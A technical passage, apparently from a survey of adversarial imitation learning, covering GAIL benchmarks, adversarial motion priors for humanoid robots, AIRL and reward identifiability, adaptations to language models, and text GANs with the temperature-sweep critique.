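| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
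| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations, or about 200 state-action pairs, GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper, while behavioral cloning failed. On Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, cloning did better than GAIL. Both older feature-based methods scored worse than random actions on Ant.

The exact scores are less certain than the overall pattern. On the five walking and running tasks, each score comes from a single trained policy, and cloning's score on Walker fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18. GAIL's always-positive reward favours long episodes, which may explain some of its lead on Hopper but can't explain its lead on HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length.

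Unlike behavioral cloning, GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment during training. It used 25 million state-action pairs from this interaction on most of the walking and running tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward.

### Why a few demonstrations can be enough

A cloned policy has to learn from the demonstrations what to do in every state it may reach. In GAIL, the demonstrations only need to show the discriminator which states and actions are typical of the expert. The policy learns by trial and error how to reach those states and return to them after a mistake. This works if the discriminator can generalise from a few hundred state-action pairs to similar ones, and if the policy can easily practise many times, as it can in a simulator.

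Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would greatly reduce the interaction with the environment that GAIL needs. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also initialises the reward from the clone, setting it to the log-probability that the cloned policy gives to each action. For a perfect clone, this reward differs from the true reward only by terms that cancel along a trajectory, so it ranks policies in the same order.

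GAIL can produce a poor policy even when training is long and stable. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applied GAIL to a robotic version of a tabletop game in which players hit a ball with a peg, with a trained policy as the expert. The imitating policy played poorly, even though the discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, which could suggest that the policy had nearly matched the expert. The discriminator had correctly learned that the expert keeps the peg close to the ball, but its scores varied so little that the policy got only a weak reward for doing so.

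### An agent that follows spoken-style instructions

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group applied GAIL to language and vision in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). People provided the demonstrations by controlling robots in a simulated playroom. One person, the setter, typed a request or question, such as "please lift the object next to the magenta table", and another, the solver, carried it out or answered it. The group recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of interaction.

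The discriminator saw short sequences of images and text, but not the solver's actions. The agent learned from the discriminator's reward to reach the kinds of situations that people reach, and learned from behaviour cloning which actions people take. With such detailed input, a discriminator can memorise the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one recording and ignore what the person was doing. The group therefore randomly cropped and rotated the images, and also trained the discriminator to match instructions to the scenes they came from.

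People then watched recordings of the trained solvers and judged whether they had succeeded:

| Training | Success as solver |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20% |
| Cloning plus auxiliary tasks | 37% |
| The same plus GAIL | 47% |
| The same plus replayed human instructions | 57% |

Human solvers succeeded more than 90% of the time. The auxiliary tasks, which taught the agent to connect words with what it saw, added more than GAIL did. The last row improves the same adversarial training by replacing the setter agent's often faulty instructions with recorded human ones in half of the practice episodes. The best agent succeeded 59% of the time when people gave it instructions live.

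Without behavioural cloning, GAIL failed even on a simpler task, putting a named object on a bed, where the agent never improved on its random starting behaviour. An untrained agent almost never does anything human-like, so the discriminator has little to reward.

The agents trained with GAIL also assigned lower probabilities to people's actions in held-out recordings than the cloned agents did, although they completed more tasks. Predicting a person's next action and completing the person's task are evidently different skills.

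### Robot and character motion

The most active research building on GAIL trains simulated characters and humanoid robots to move naturally. *AMP* (Peng, Ma et al., 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors, in which a discriminator judges only the style of movement, because a formula for natural walking is hard to write. An ordinary hand-written reward defines the task, such as hitting a target, which is easy to specify. In the experiments with tasks, each reward had a weight of one half.

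Recordings of human movement show how a body's position changes but not what commands its muscles received. The discriminator therefore classifies pairs of successive states instead of states and actions, as in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018). Peng and colleagues trained it to output 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the policy's, then converted its output to a style reward between 0 and 1. Most of the demonstrations came from human actors, and some were artists' animations.

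The largest dataset had 56 clips from eight people, just over seven minutes in total. A simulated humanoid trained on these clips walked at low target speeds, jogged at medium ones and ran at high ones, without any program to choose a clip. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on following a target direction and speed. When trained only on walking clips, it scored 0.46 because it never learned to run. Another character, trained on separate clips of walking and punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

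The older alternative, motion tracking, rewards a character for matching one recording moment by moment. It usually copied single clips more closely than the motion prior did. For a walk, its average error in joint positions was 1.8 centimetres, compared with 3.0 for the motion prior. On a front flip, the character trained with the motion prior failed to flip and shuffled forwards to avoid falling. But a motion prior can draw on many unsorted clips at once.

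Researchers now use the method widely on humanoid robots, often giving the discriminator's reward a small weight. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the task reward a weight of 0.9 and the discriminator's style reward 0.1, so that training prioritizes following commands. It uses 127 clips of human walking as demonstrations.

A single discriminator can also blend different movements together. *T-GMP* (2026) warns that distinct styles may merge when several suit the same task, and gives the discriminator terrain information so that the style it rewards can vary with the surface. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains four discriminators on 90 human clips, one for each direction the robot can dodge. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) switches to a separate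 discriminator when the robot has to get up from a fall.

Performance also depends on the discriminator's inputs. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced body poses with physical quantities such as momentum and contact forces, and used computed trajectories instead of human recordings as demonstrations. At an 80% success rate, its robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with a standard motion prior, and it recovered in about half the time. Matching the physics of balanced motion was apparently more useful for staying upright than matching human poses.

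### When the policy writes text

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Without discounting, the occupancy measure of a state and the next token is the probability that the policy writes that text followed by that token. Matching the expert's occupancy measure therefore means matching the distribution over whole replies. Since the state contains everything written so far, the guarantee about rewards covers any reward for a complete reply.

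However, the next state is always known, so interacting with the environment no longer teaches the policy where its actions lead. That learning was why GAIL could work with few demonstrations. SFT already targets the same distribution by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, with no discriminator or sampling. This raises the question of what reinforcement learning adds.

The main results of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) concern learning from preferences. The paper proves that training a reward model and then a policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of functions and optimisation is perfect. This is because sampling from the policy cannot add information that the original data lacked.

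A further theorem applies to demonstrations. It concerns self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats demonstrations as preferred outputs and the policy's own samples as rejected ones, and scores both with the policy's own log-probabilities. In a version with a linear loss, each update raises the log-probability of demonstrations and lowers that of samples. The second part averages to zero. If the policy writes reply A with probability $p$ and reply B with probability $1-p$, the average slope of its log-probabilities is

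$$p\cdot\frac{1}{p}-(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}=0$$

This leaves exactly the SFT update. The theorem doesn't cover GAIL, whose discriminator is a separate network with a different loss.

In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still helped. They used human preferences to train models to summarise posts in two ways, with the same starting model, data and optimiser. The first method fitted the policy directly to the human comparisons. The second trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to rank new summaries from the policy. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

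They argue that the advantage arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited dataset may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by this rule. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one point at most when the summaries were only two words long, and it disappeared when the score was the overlap with a human-written reference summary, since a judge would then need to know the reference.

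The same argument could support discriminators, because it is often easier to tell a clerk's letter from a draft than to write the letter. But the simple rule a discriminator learns may be to look for the old telephone number. The labels in the summarising experiments, by contrast, reflected people's opinions about quality.

Another explanation is that the student model can't represent its teacher. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained teachers with reinforcement learning on arithmetic and mathematics problems, then trained students from the same starting model. SFT matched the teachers, and on-policy training gave no gain in accuracy or speed. When they used a much stronger teacher from another model family for one of these tasks, SFT fell well short of the teacher. They also proved that training on fixed demonstrations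 can fail here even without compounding errors, because a strong teacher may rarely produce the kind of answer that a weak student can learn.

In a related result for sequential tasks, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can ask the expert what to do in states the learner has reached only needs to represent how much reward the expert would go on to earn after each action. This can be much simpler than representing the expert's full behaviour. Their method beat behavioural cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

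Both results favour on-policy training but assume more help from the expert than GAIL gets. Viano and colleagues' learner queries the expert for actions, and Zhang and colleagues' student receives the probability the teacher assigns to the student's answer. GAIL's discriminator has to estimate how expert-like an answer is from a fixed set of examples.

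## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL)

A successful run of GAIL ends with a policy that acts like the expert and a discriminator that outputs $D = 1/2$ everywhere. The policy is useful only while the expert's way of acting still works. If a robot has learned one route through a maze and someone moves a wall into its path, the robot will run into the wall, and the discriminator can't be used to train it to take another route. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which changes the discriminator so that part of it stays usable as a reward.

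### A discriminator that contains the policy

AIRL's discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The network learns only $f$. The program fills in $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Dividing $D$ by $1-D$ and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D}=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

These log-odds are the policy's reward. Summed over a trajectory, they amount to the total of $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

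An ordinary discriminator learns the whole log-odds, so it must change whenever the policy does. In AIRL, the $-\log\pi$ term updates automatically with the policy. Once the policy matches the expert, $D=1/2$ requires $\exp f=\pi$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In the earlier example with two replies, the clerks send A 80% of the time. When the policy does the same, both replies earn a reward of zero, but $f$ is $-0.22$ for A and $-1.61$ for B, so $f$ still ranks A first.

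The idea behind AIRL comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They considered GANs whose generator can compute the probability of its own outputs, as a language model can. The discriminator uses this probability directly, so it only has to estimate the distribution of the demonstrations. They proved that training such a GAN is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that an expert's trajectories become exponentially rarer as their total reward falls.

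Finn and colleagues applied the discriminator to complete trajectories, while AIRL applies it to single steps. When Fu and colleagues tried the trajectory version on HalfCheetah, the policy scored −671, compared with −988 for random actions and 1,840 for AIRL. Kang notes that the single-step discriminator is a local substitute that leads to the same kind of updates as the trajectory version, but does not follow exactly from it.

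### Many rewards for the same behaviour

A reward equal to the expert's log-probabilities only encourages the policy to do what the expert would have done, and behaviour cloning estimates the same probabilities without a discriminator. A robot that has to find a new route through a changed maze needs a reward for reaching the goal.

The obstacle is reward shaping. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward $r$ becomes

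$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. Whatever the policy gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a hall and two rooms. A robot goes through the left door to room A or the right door to room B, then returns to the hall. The true reward is 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 in the hall. Without discounting, the potential $\Phi = 1$ in A, $-1$ in B and $0$ in the hall turns this into a reward of 1 for taking the left door, −1 for taking the right door and 0 for returning. A robot trained on either reward learns to take the left door. If the rooms are then swapped, a robot trained on the true reward learns to take the right door, but one trained on the door reward still goes left and gets a true reward of −1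 on every round trip.

Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy leaves the reward ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ values. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so one number per state remains free.

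### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The reward term $g$ depends only on the current state, and the term $h$ is meant to absorb any potential-based shaping. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

The rooms show how this can work. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the robot can also wait in the hall. The theory assumes an expert that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's long-term value. Being in room A has a value 2 higher than being in room B, so the expert takes the left door $e^{1.8}\approx 6$ times as often as the right. Both moves start in the hall, so only $h$ can account for the difference. This means $0.9\,(h(A)-h(B))=1.8$, so $h(A)-h(B)=2$. The robot must return from either room, so $f=\log 1=0$ for both moves back. Therefore $g(A)-g(B)=h(A)-h(B)=2$,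 the true difference in reward.

Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. Kang analyses what goes wrong when each condition fails:

| Condition | Without it |
|---|---|
| The true reward and $g$ depend only on the state | $g$ can absorb any shaping |
| Each action has a single, certain outcome | Errors in $h$ can average out over random outcomes |
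| Chains of links connect all states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step | $h$ can be off by a different amount in each unconnected group, and $g$ shifts to compensate |
| The policy matches the expert and the discriminator is perfect | $f$ need not describe the expert's choices |

Waiting matters in the example because being able to stay in the hall links the hall to the rooms. The rooms are already linked to each other because the hall leads to both. Without the option to wait, AIRL could still recover the difference between the rooms, but not how either compares with the hall.

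### The changed maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned reward still works when the environment changes. In one task, a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze, and the way around moved from the left in training to the right in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

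| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. The ant learned to turn around and crawl on its two hind legs, and scored about 41% of what it achieved with the true reward.

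GAIL's failure is unsurprising because its policy received no further training after the change. The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is more informative, since both trained new policies in the changed environment and only the state-only reward transferred. However, restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On ordinary HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643.

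Fu and colleagues also warn that a reward from the end of training can be hard to use to train a new policy from scratch, because it fits the latest policy's behaviour and loses the signal that guided earlier policies. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

### Does the reward really transfer?

Later researchers often got poor transfer from AIRL. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the method and blame soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that others had substituted for TRPO because it learns from fewer trials. SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward, and they prove that if the expert is optimal without this bonus, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the original environment.

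To fix this, they learn the reward with PPO, then use SAC to train a new policy in the changed environment. They tested this on three maze changes and two changes to the ant's legs. In all five, it came close to a policy trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly. The result also held for rewards saved at several randomly chosen points late in training. Entropy may not fully explain the difference, though, because Fu and colleagues also used an entropy bonus in their maze experiment, and their reward transferred.

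Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in the original theory. In their example, a middle state leads at random to itself or to one of two end states, which can't be left once entered. All three states are linked, but AIRL can't recover the reward. They propose instead that the rank of $P-I$ must be one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same condition and calls the original condition overly restrictive.

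The rank condition can't be sufficient, however. A lift with no buttons that stops at every floor in a fixed order meets the condition, but it would behave the same way under any reward, so its behaviour can't reveal one. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that the rooms example relied on. Kang gives a stricter requirement for random environments: if, in every state, a potential's expected next value is the same for every available action, the potential must be constant. Actions must therefore differ enough in where they lead. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related negative result for environments with variables that no action affects, such as the weather.

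Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve ambiguity about the reward that more demonstrations from the first can't. Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to rewards estimated from demonstrations. It guarantees transfer to any new environment only when there are at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, and with one expert it covers only small changes to the environment. AIRL's success in the maze therefore relied on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, which suits a task with a fixed goal location.

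### Why the theorem fails for text

Text generation meets the condition that outcomes are certain, but fails the condition on links. "Your refund" and "Your letter" are linked because "Your" can lead to either. "Your refund" can only follow "Your", so it is linked only to the other one-token continuations of "Your". "Your refund was" belongs to a separate group. The one-token continuations of each unfinished text form their own group, and $h$ can be off by a different amount in each group.

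Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards doesn't help either. In text generation, the state is the text so far, which includes the token just chosen, so a reward for reaching a state is in effect a reward for choosing that token.

Without discounting, and with the potential set to zero at the end of every reply, the shaping terms cancel over a complete reply except for a constant that depends on the prompt. The clerks' letters can therefore determine the total reward of each reply relative to others for the same prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. The clerks would write the same letters whether a reward for quoting the file number fell on the number itself, the sentence before it or the closing line. Under the theory's assumptions, the total is the log-probability that a clerk would send the reply, which SFT estimates directly.

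A reward learned from text seldom has to transfer to an environment with different rules. It would be more useful for ranking new answers or finding the step where an argument goes wrong. Shaping does not change the ranking of complete answers to one prompt, but it can change the score of any single step.

### Learned rewards for reasoning

Researchers have adapted AIRL to language models that reason step by step. *AIRL-S* (2025) learns a reward for each reasoning step and uses it both to train the policy and to guide a search for answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar present R-AIRL, which keeps the log-odds reward but drops the $\pi$ term and the split into $g$ and $h$. The recovery theorem therefore does not apply to it.

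R-AIRL also changes the labels, because Fanconi and colleagues expected that a discriminator trained to separate expert solutions from the policy's would mostly learn style. They label a policy's solution positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and negative otherwise. They also use expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as negatives. The classifier can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

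They trained three models on three sets of demonstrations: human solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), model-written solutions to questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), and model-written medical reasoning that doctors had checked (MedReason). The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after SFT and after R-AIRL with last-token scoring.

| Model | GSM8K: SFT / R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro: SFT / R-AIRL | MedReason: SFT / R-AIRL |
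|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 85.8 | 48.1 / 48.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 79.5 / 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 / 90.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine cases, but the gains were large only on GSM8K. Scoring every token was less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B fell to 38.4% on GSM8K when trained this way. When the expert's answer is correct, comparing final answers provides much of the same check as a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free. Some of the advantage over SFT may come from this comparison.

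Using the same reward to choose the best of 16 sampled answers beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the policy that had fallen to 38.4%, but that policy remained far behind the one trained with last-token scoring. Rewards trained with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B also improved the choice among answers from a separately trained Qwen2.5-7B in all 18 combinations of reward and task.

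One experiment inserted a single wrong number or operator into correct GSM8K solutions and checked whether the reward dropped most sharply near the error. With Llama3.1-8B and a score for every token, the sharpest drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Shaping would allow the penalty to fall elsewhere in the solution, so this accuracy probably comes from the labels, which included expert solutions with similar inserted errors.

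## Text GANs: SeqGAN and its successors

From about 2016 to 2020, researchers tried to train GANs to generate text. Large language models trained to predict the next token on huge collections of text have since replaced these text GANs, and recent adversarial methods start from such models. The early work still matters because it established how to train a text model on a discriminator's score. It also led to a reassessment showing that a simple adjustment to an ordinary language model matched or beat most of the reported gains.

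Papers on text GANs call the policy the generator. They usually compare it with a model trained only by likelihood, which means next-token prediction on the demonstrations, as in SFT. The main reason they give for using GANs is exposure bias, their term for the mismatch described earlier between training on human text and continuing the model's own text.

### Why the gradient stops at a sampled token

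The gradient that trains an image generator doesn't reach a text generator, because sampling a word blocks it.

Suppose the generator gives "Monday" a probability of 0.60 and "Tuesday" 0.40. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Monday" if the number is below 0.60, and "Tuesday" otherwise. If it draws 0.30, it writes "Monday", as it would if the probability of "Monday" were 0.59 or 0.61. The discriminator receives the same sentence each time and returns the same score, so the derivative of the score with respect to that probability is zero, except at exactly 0.30, where the word changes to "Tuesday" and the score jumps.

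Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that the discriminator's feedback can't be used to change a word slightly, because the vocabulary probably has no word that matches such a small change.

One way around this is to skip the sampling and give the discriminator the generator's full list of probabilities. The gradient can then reach the generator, but human text never consists of 60% "Monday" and 40% "Tuesday", so the discriminator can easily recognise generated text. The more common solution is REINFORCE, which needs only the discriminator's score, not its gradient. Its gradient estimates are right on average but very noisy. In *ReGAN*, Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues (2018) tested two less noisy estimators on strings such as "x+x". One of them, RELAX, did better than REINFORCE on strings of three symbols but slightly worse on strings of fifteen.

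### SeqGAN

A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words were good. SeqGAN therefore estimates a separate value for each token:

1. Pretrain the generator, a small recurrent network, on the demonstrations by likelihood training.
2. Pretrain the discriminator to separate complete demonstrations from complete generated sequences.
3. Write a new sequence with the generator. At each token, let a copy of the generator complete the unfinished sequence $N$ times, and average the discriminator's scores for the completions.
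4. Update the generator with a policy gradient that weights each token's log-probability by this average.
5. After a set number of updates, retrain the discriminator on the demonstrations and an equal number of new generated sequences, then return to step 3.

If $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens and $Y^1,\dots,Y^N$ are the completions, the value of token $t$ is

$$Q(y_{1:t})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D(Y^n)$$

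For the last token there is nothing left to complete, so the value is the score of the sequence itself.

Suppose a draft letter continues with "I hope". Many good sentences begin with "I", so the discriminator's scores for completions after that word might average 0.5. After "I hope", most completions continue with "this letter finds you well", which no clerk writes, and the average drops to 0.2. The update then reinforces "I" more than "hope". Scoring each token this way takes a lot of computation, since a sequence of 20 tokens with five completions per token requires about 100 extra sequences.

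Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on synthetic data. They gave a recurrent network random weights, called it the oracle, and used it to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 meaningless tokens. Because the oracle's probabilities are known, they could score a generator's output exactly, using the average negative log-likelihood of its sequences under the oracle. Lower scores are better. Random tokens scored 10.31, likelihood training 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. Scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into likelihood training, scored 8.99. A policy gradient scored 8.95 when its reward was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts.

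Yu and colleagues chose this score because the oracle stands in for a human reader judging whether a person would plausibly write a text. They also trained models on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the likelihood model's.

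### Adversarial dialogue generation

Chatbots of the time often gave dull answers such as "I don't know", which fit almost any question. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) trained a discriminator on film and television subtitles to tell human replies from generated ones. Its input was the reply and the two lines of dialogue before it, so it could penalise a fluent reply that didn't fit the conversation.

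"Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation" also tested two ways to give each word its own reward. If the question is "what's your name" and the generator answers "I don't know", a single low score for the whole reply discourages all three words, although "I" is a good start. The first method, taken from SeqGAN, completed each unfinished reply five times. The second used a discriminator that scored unfinished replies directly, which was much faster but less accurate. The first method worked better when there was enough computing time.

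Training with the discriminator's reward alone broke down within hours, even from a pretrained generator. Once the generator got worse, the discriminator gave all its replies low scores, and the generator couldn't learn from those scores what a good reply would be. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating adversarial updates with ordinary likelihood updates on human replies.

Human judges compared the adversarial model with a strong earlier system, which produced many candidate replies and ranked them partly by how well the original message could be predicted from each one. For single replies, the judges preferred the adversarial model in 62% of cases and the earlier system in 18%. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. Adversarial training did not clearly improve machine translation. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps more when many different outputs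 would be acceptable.

They also tested whether a classifier can reliably judge the system's replies. After training the system, they trained a separate classifier, the evaluator, to tell its replies from human ones. Their measure, adversarial success, is the evaluator's error rate, and 0.5 would mean that the evaluator can't tell them apart. But a useless evaluator would also produce 0.5, so they gave it four tasks where the correct error rate was known. In one, it had to separate real conversations from random lines, which a good evaluator should do perfectly. Across the four tasks, its error rate was off by 0.19 on average. That is about four times the difference between the best adversarial model, at 0.098, and a likelihood model that always picks its most probable word, at 0.049, so the measure is too crude to rank systems this close together.

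When the likelihood model sampled its words at random according to their probabilities, its adversarial success rose to 0.37, far above the adversarial model's, yet many of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how well a classifier could tell a system's replies from human replies taken at random from other conversations. Accuracy was 95% for the adversarial model but only 68% for the sampled replies, which had confused the evaluator largely because they were random.

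### More feedback for the generator

*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) introduces LeakGAN. In addition to a score, LeakGAN gives the generator the discriminator's internal features at every step. These features are the list of numbers from which the discriminator computes $D$. The generator has a manager, which turns the features into a goal, and a worker, which chooses the next word to move towards that goal. LeakGAN has one round of likelihood training after every 15 rounds of adversarial training.

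LeakGAN scored 7.04 on the oracle test, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 5.75 for sequences from the oracle itself. With sequences of 40 tokens, LeakGAN scored 7.19 and the likelihood model scored 10.41. On human-written news, readers took 55% of LeakGAN's sentences for real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of the real ones. This test did not include a likelihood model. Guo and colleagues also sampled from LeakGAN at a lower temperature than they used in training, which turned out to be important.

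*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) changed the generator's task to filling in blanks in human text, and its discriminator scores each filled-in word. The discriminator also needs the positions of the blanks as input. Without them, it can't determine which word is wrong in "the director director guided the series", since both "the associate director" and "the director expertly" would fit. A third network, the critic, predicts the total reward to come, and subtracting its prediction makes the policy gradient much less noisy.

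Fedus and colleagues then blanked out all the text, so MaskGAN had to write whole passages. For 40-word film reviews, raters preferred MaskGAN to the same network with likelihood training by 44% to 18%, and found neither better in the remaining cases. For 20-word news snippets, the margin was 35% to 26%. However, raters preferred real reviews to MaskGAN's by 62% to 17%. MaskGAN's news snippets were also less varied than those of the likelihood-trained version, with 88% of four-word sequences unique compared with 93%.

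### Why single scores misled

The oracle score is the sum of two quantities. With $\pi$ for the generator's distribution and $\rho$ for the oracle's,

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\rho(y)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)+H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the generator's entropy. A generator can therefore improve its score either by resembling the oracle more closely or by varying its output less. In the earlier example, the clerks send reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20%. A generator that matches them exactly scores 0.50. One that always sends A scores 0.22, which counts as better.

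Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters in *Language GANs Falling Short* by changing the sampling temperature. A language model scores each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 before the conversion makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable token. Changing the temperature requires no further training.

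"Language GANs Falling Short" compares likelihood models at three temperatures with the published oracle scores of four GANs, including RankGAN, which uses a discriminator that ranks sentences, and IRL-GAN, which is based on inverse reinforcement learning.

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL-GAN | 6.91 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
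| Likelihood model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.4, the likelihood model beat every GAN. It also beat the score of 5.75 that Guo and colleagues reported for the oracle's own sequences, though the two papers may have used different oracles. At a temperature of 0.001, it generated the same sequence over and over and got the best score of all.

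A fair comparison has to measure both quality and diversity. Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted the two measures against each other, which they called a temperature sweep. Each model then has a curve instead of a single point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model has higher quality at every level of diversity.

On human-written news, they measured quality with BLEU and diversity with Self-BLEU, which compares a model's sentences with one another and is high when they are repetitive. The table shows some of the single points, with scores based on sequences of up to five words.

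| Text | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beat LeakGAN on both quality and diversity. It had better quality but less diversity than SeqGAN, so these points alone don't show which of the two is better. Across the sweep, the likelihood model had better quality than every GAN trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity. It also did better on the oracle task and on measures that use a separate language model instead of BLEU. CoT, a related method that needs no reinforcement learning, matched it on the oracle task but not on news.

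Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the best published ideas and tried 300 configurations, compared with 50 for the likelihood model, so the GANs were not at a disadvantage in tuning. The best GANs had long pretraining and very small adversarial updates, so they stayed close to the likelihood model they started from.

They also found that the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Adversarial training therefore made the outputs less varied, much as lowering the temperature does, and earlier papers that measured only quality reported this as progress. Mode collapse is the extreme form of this loss of variety.

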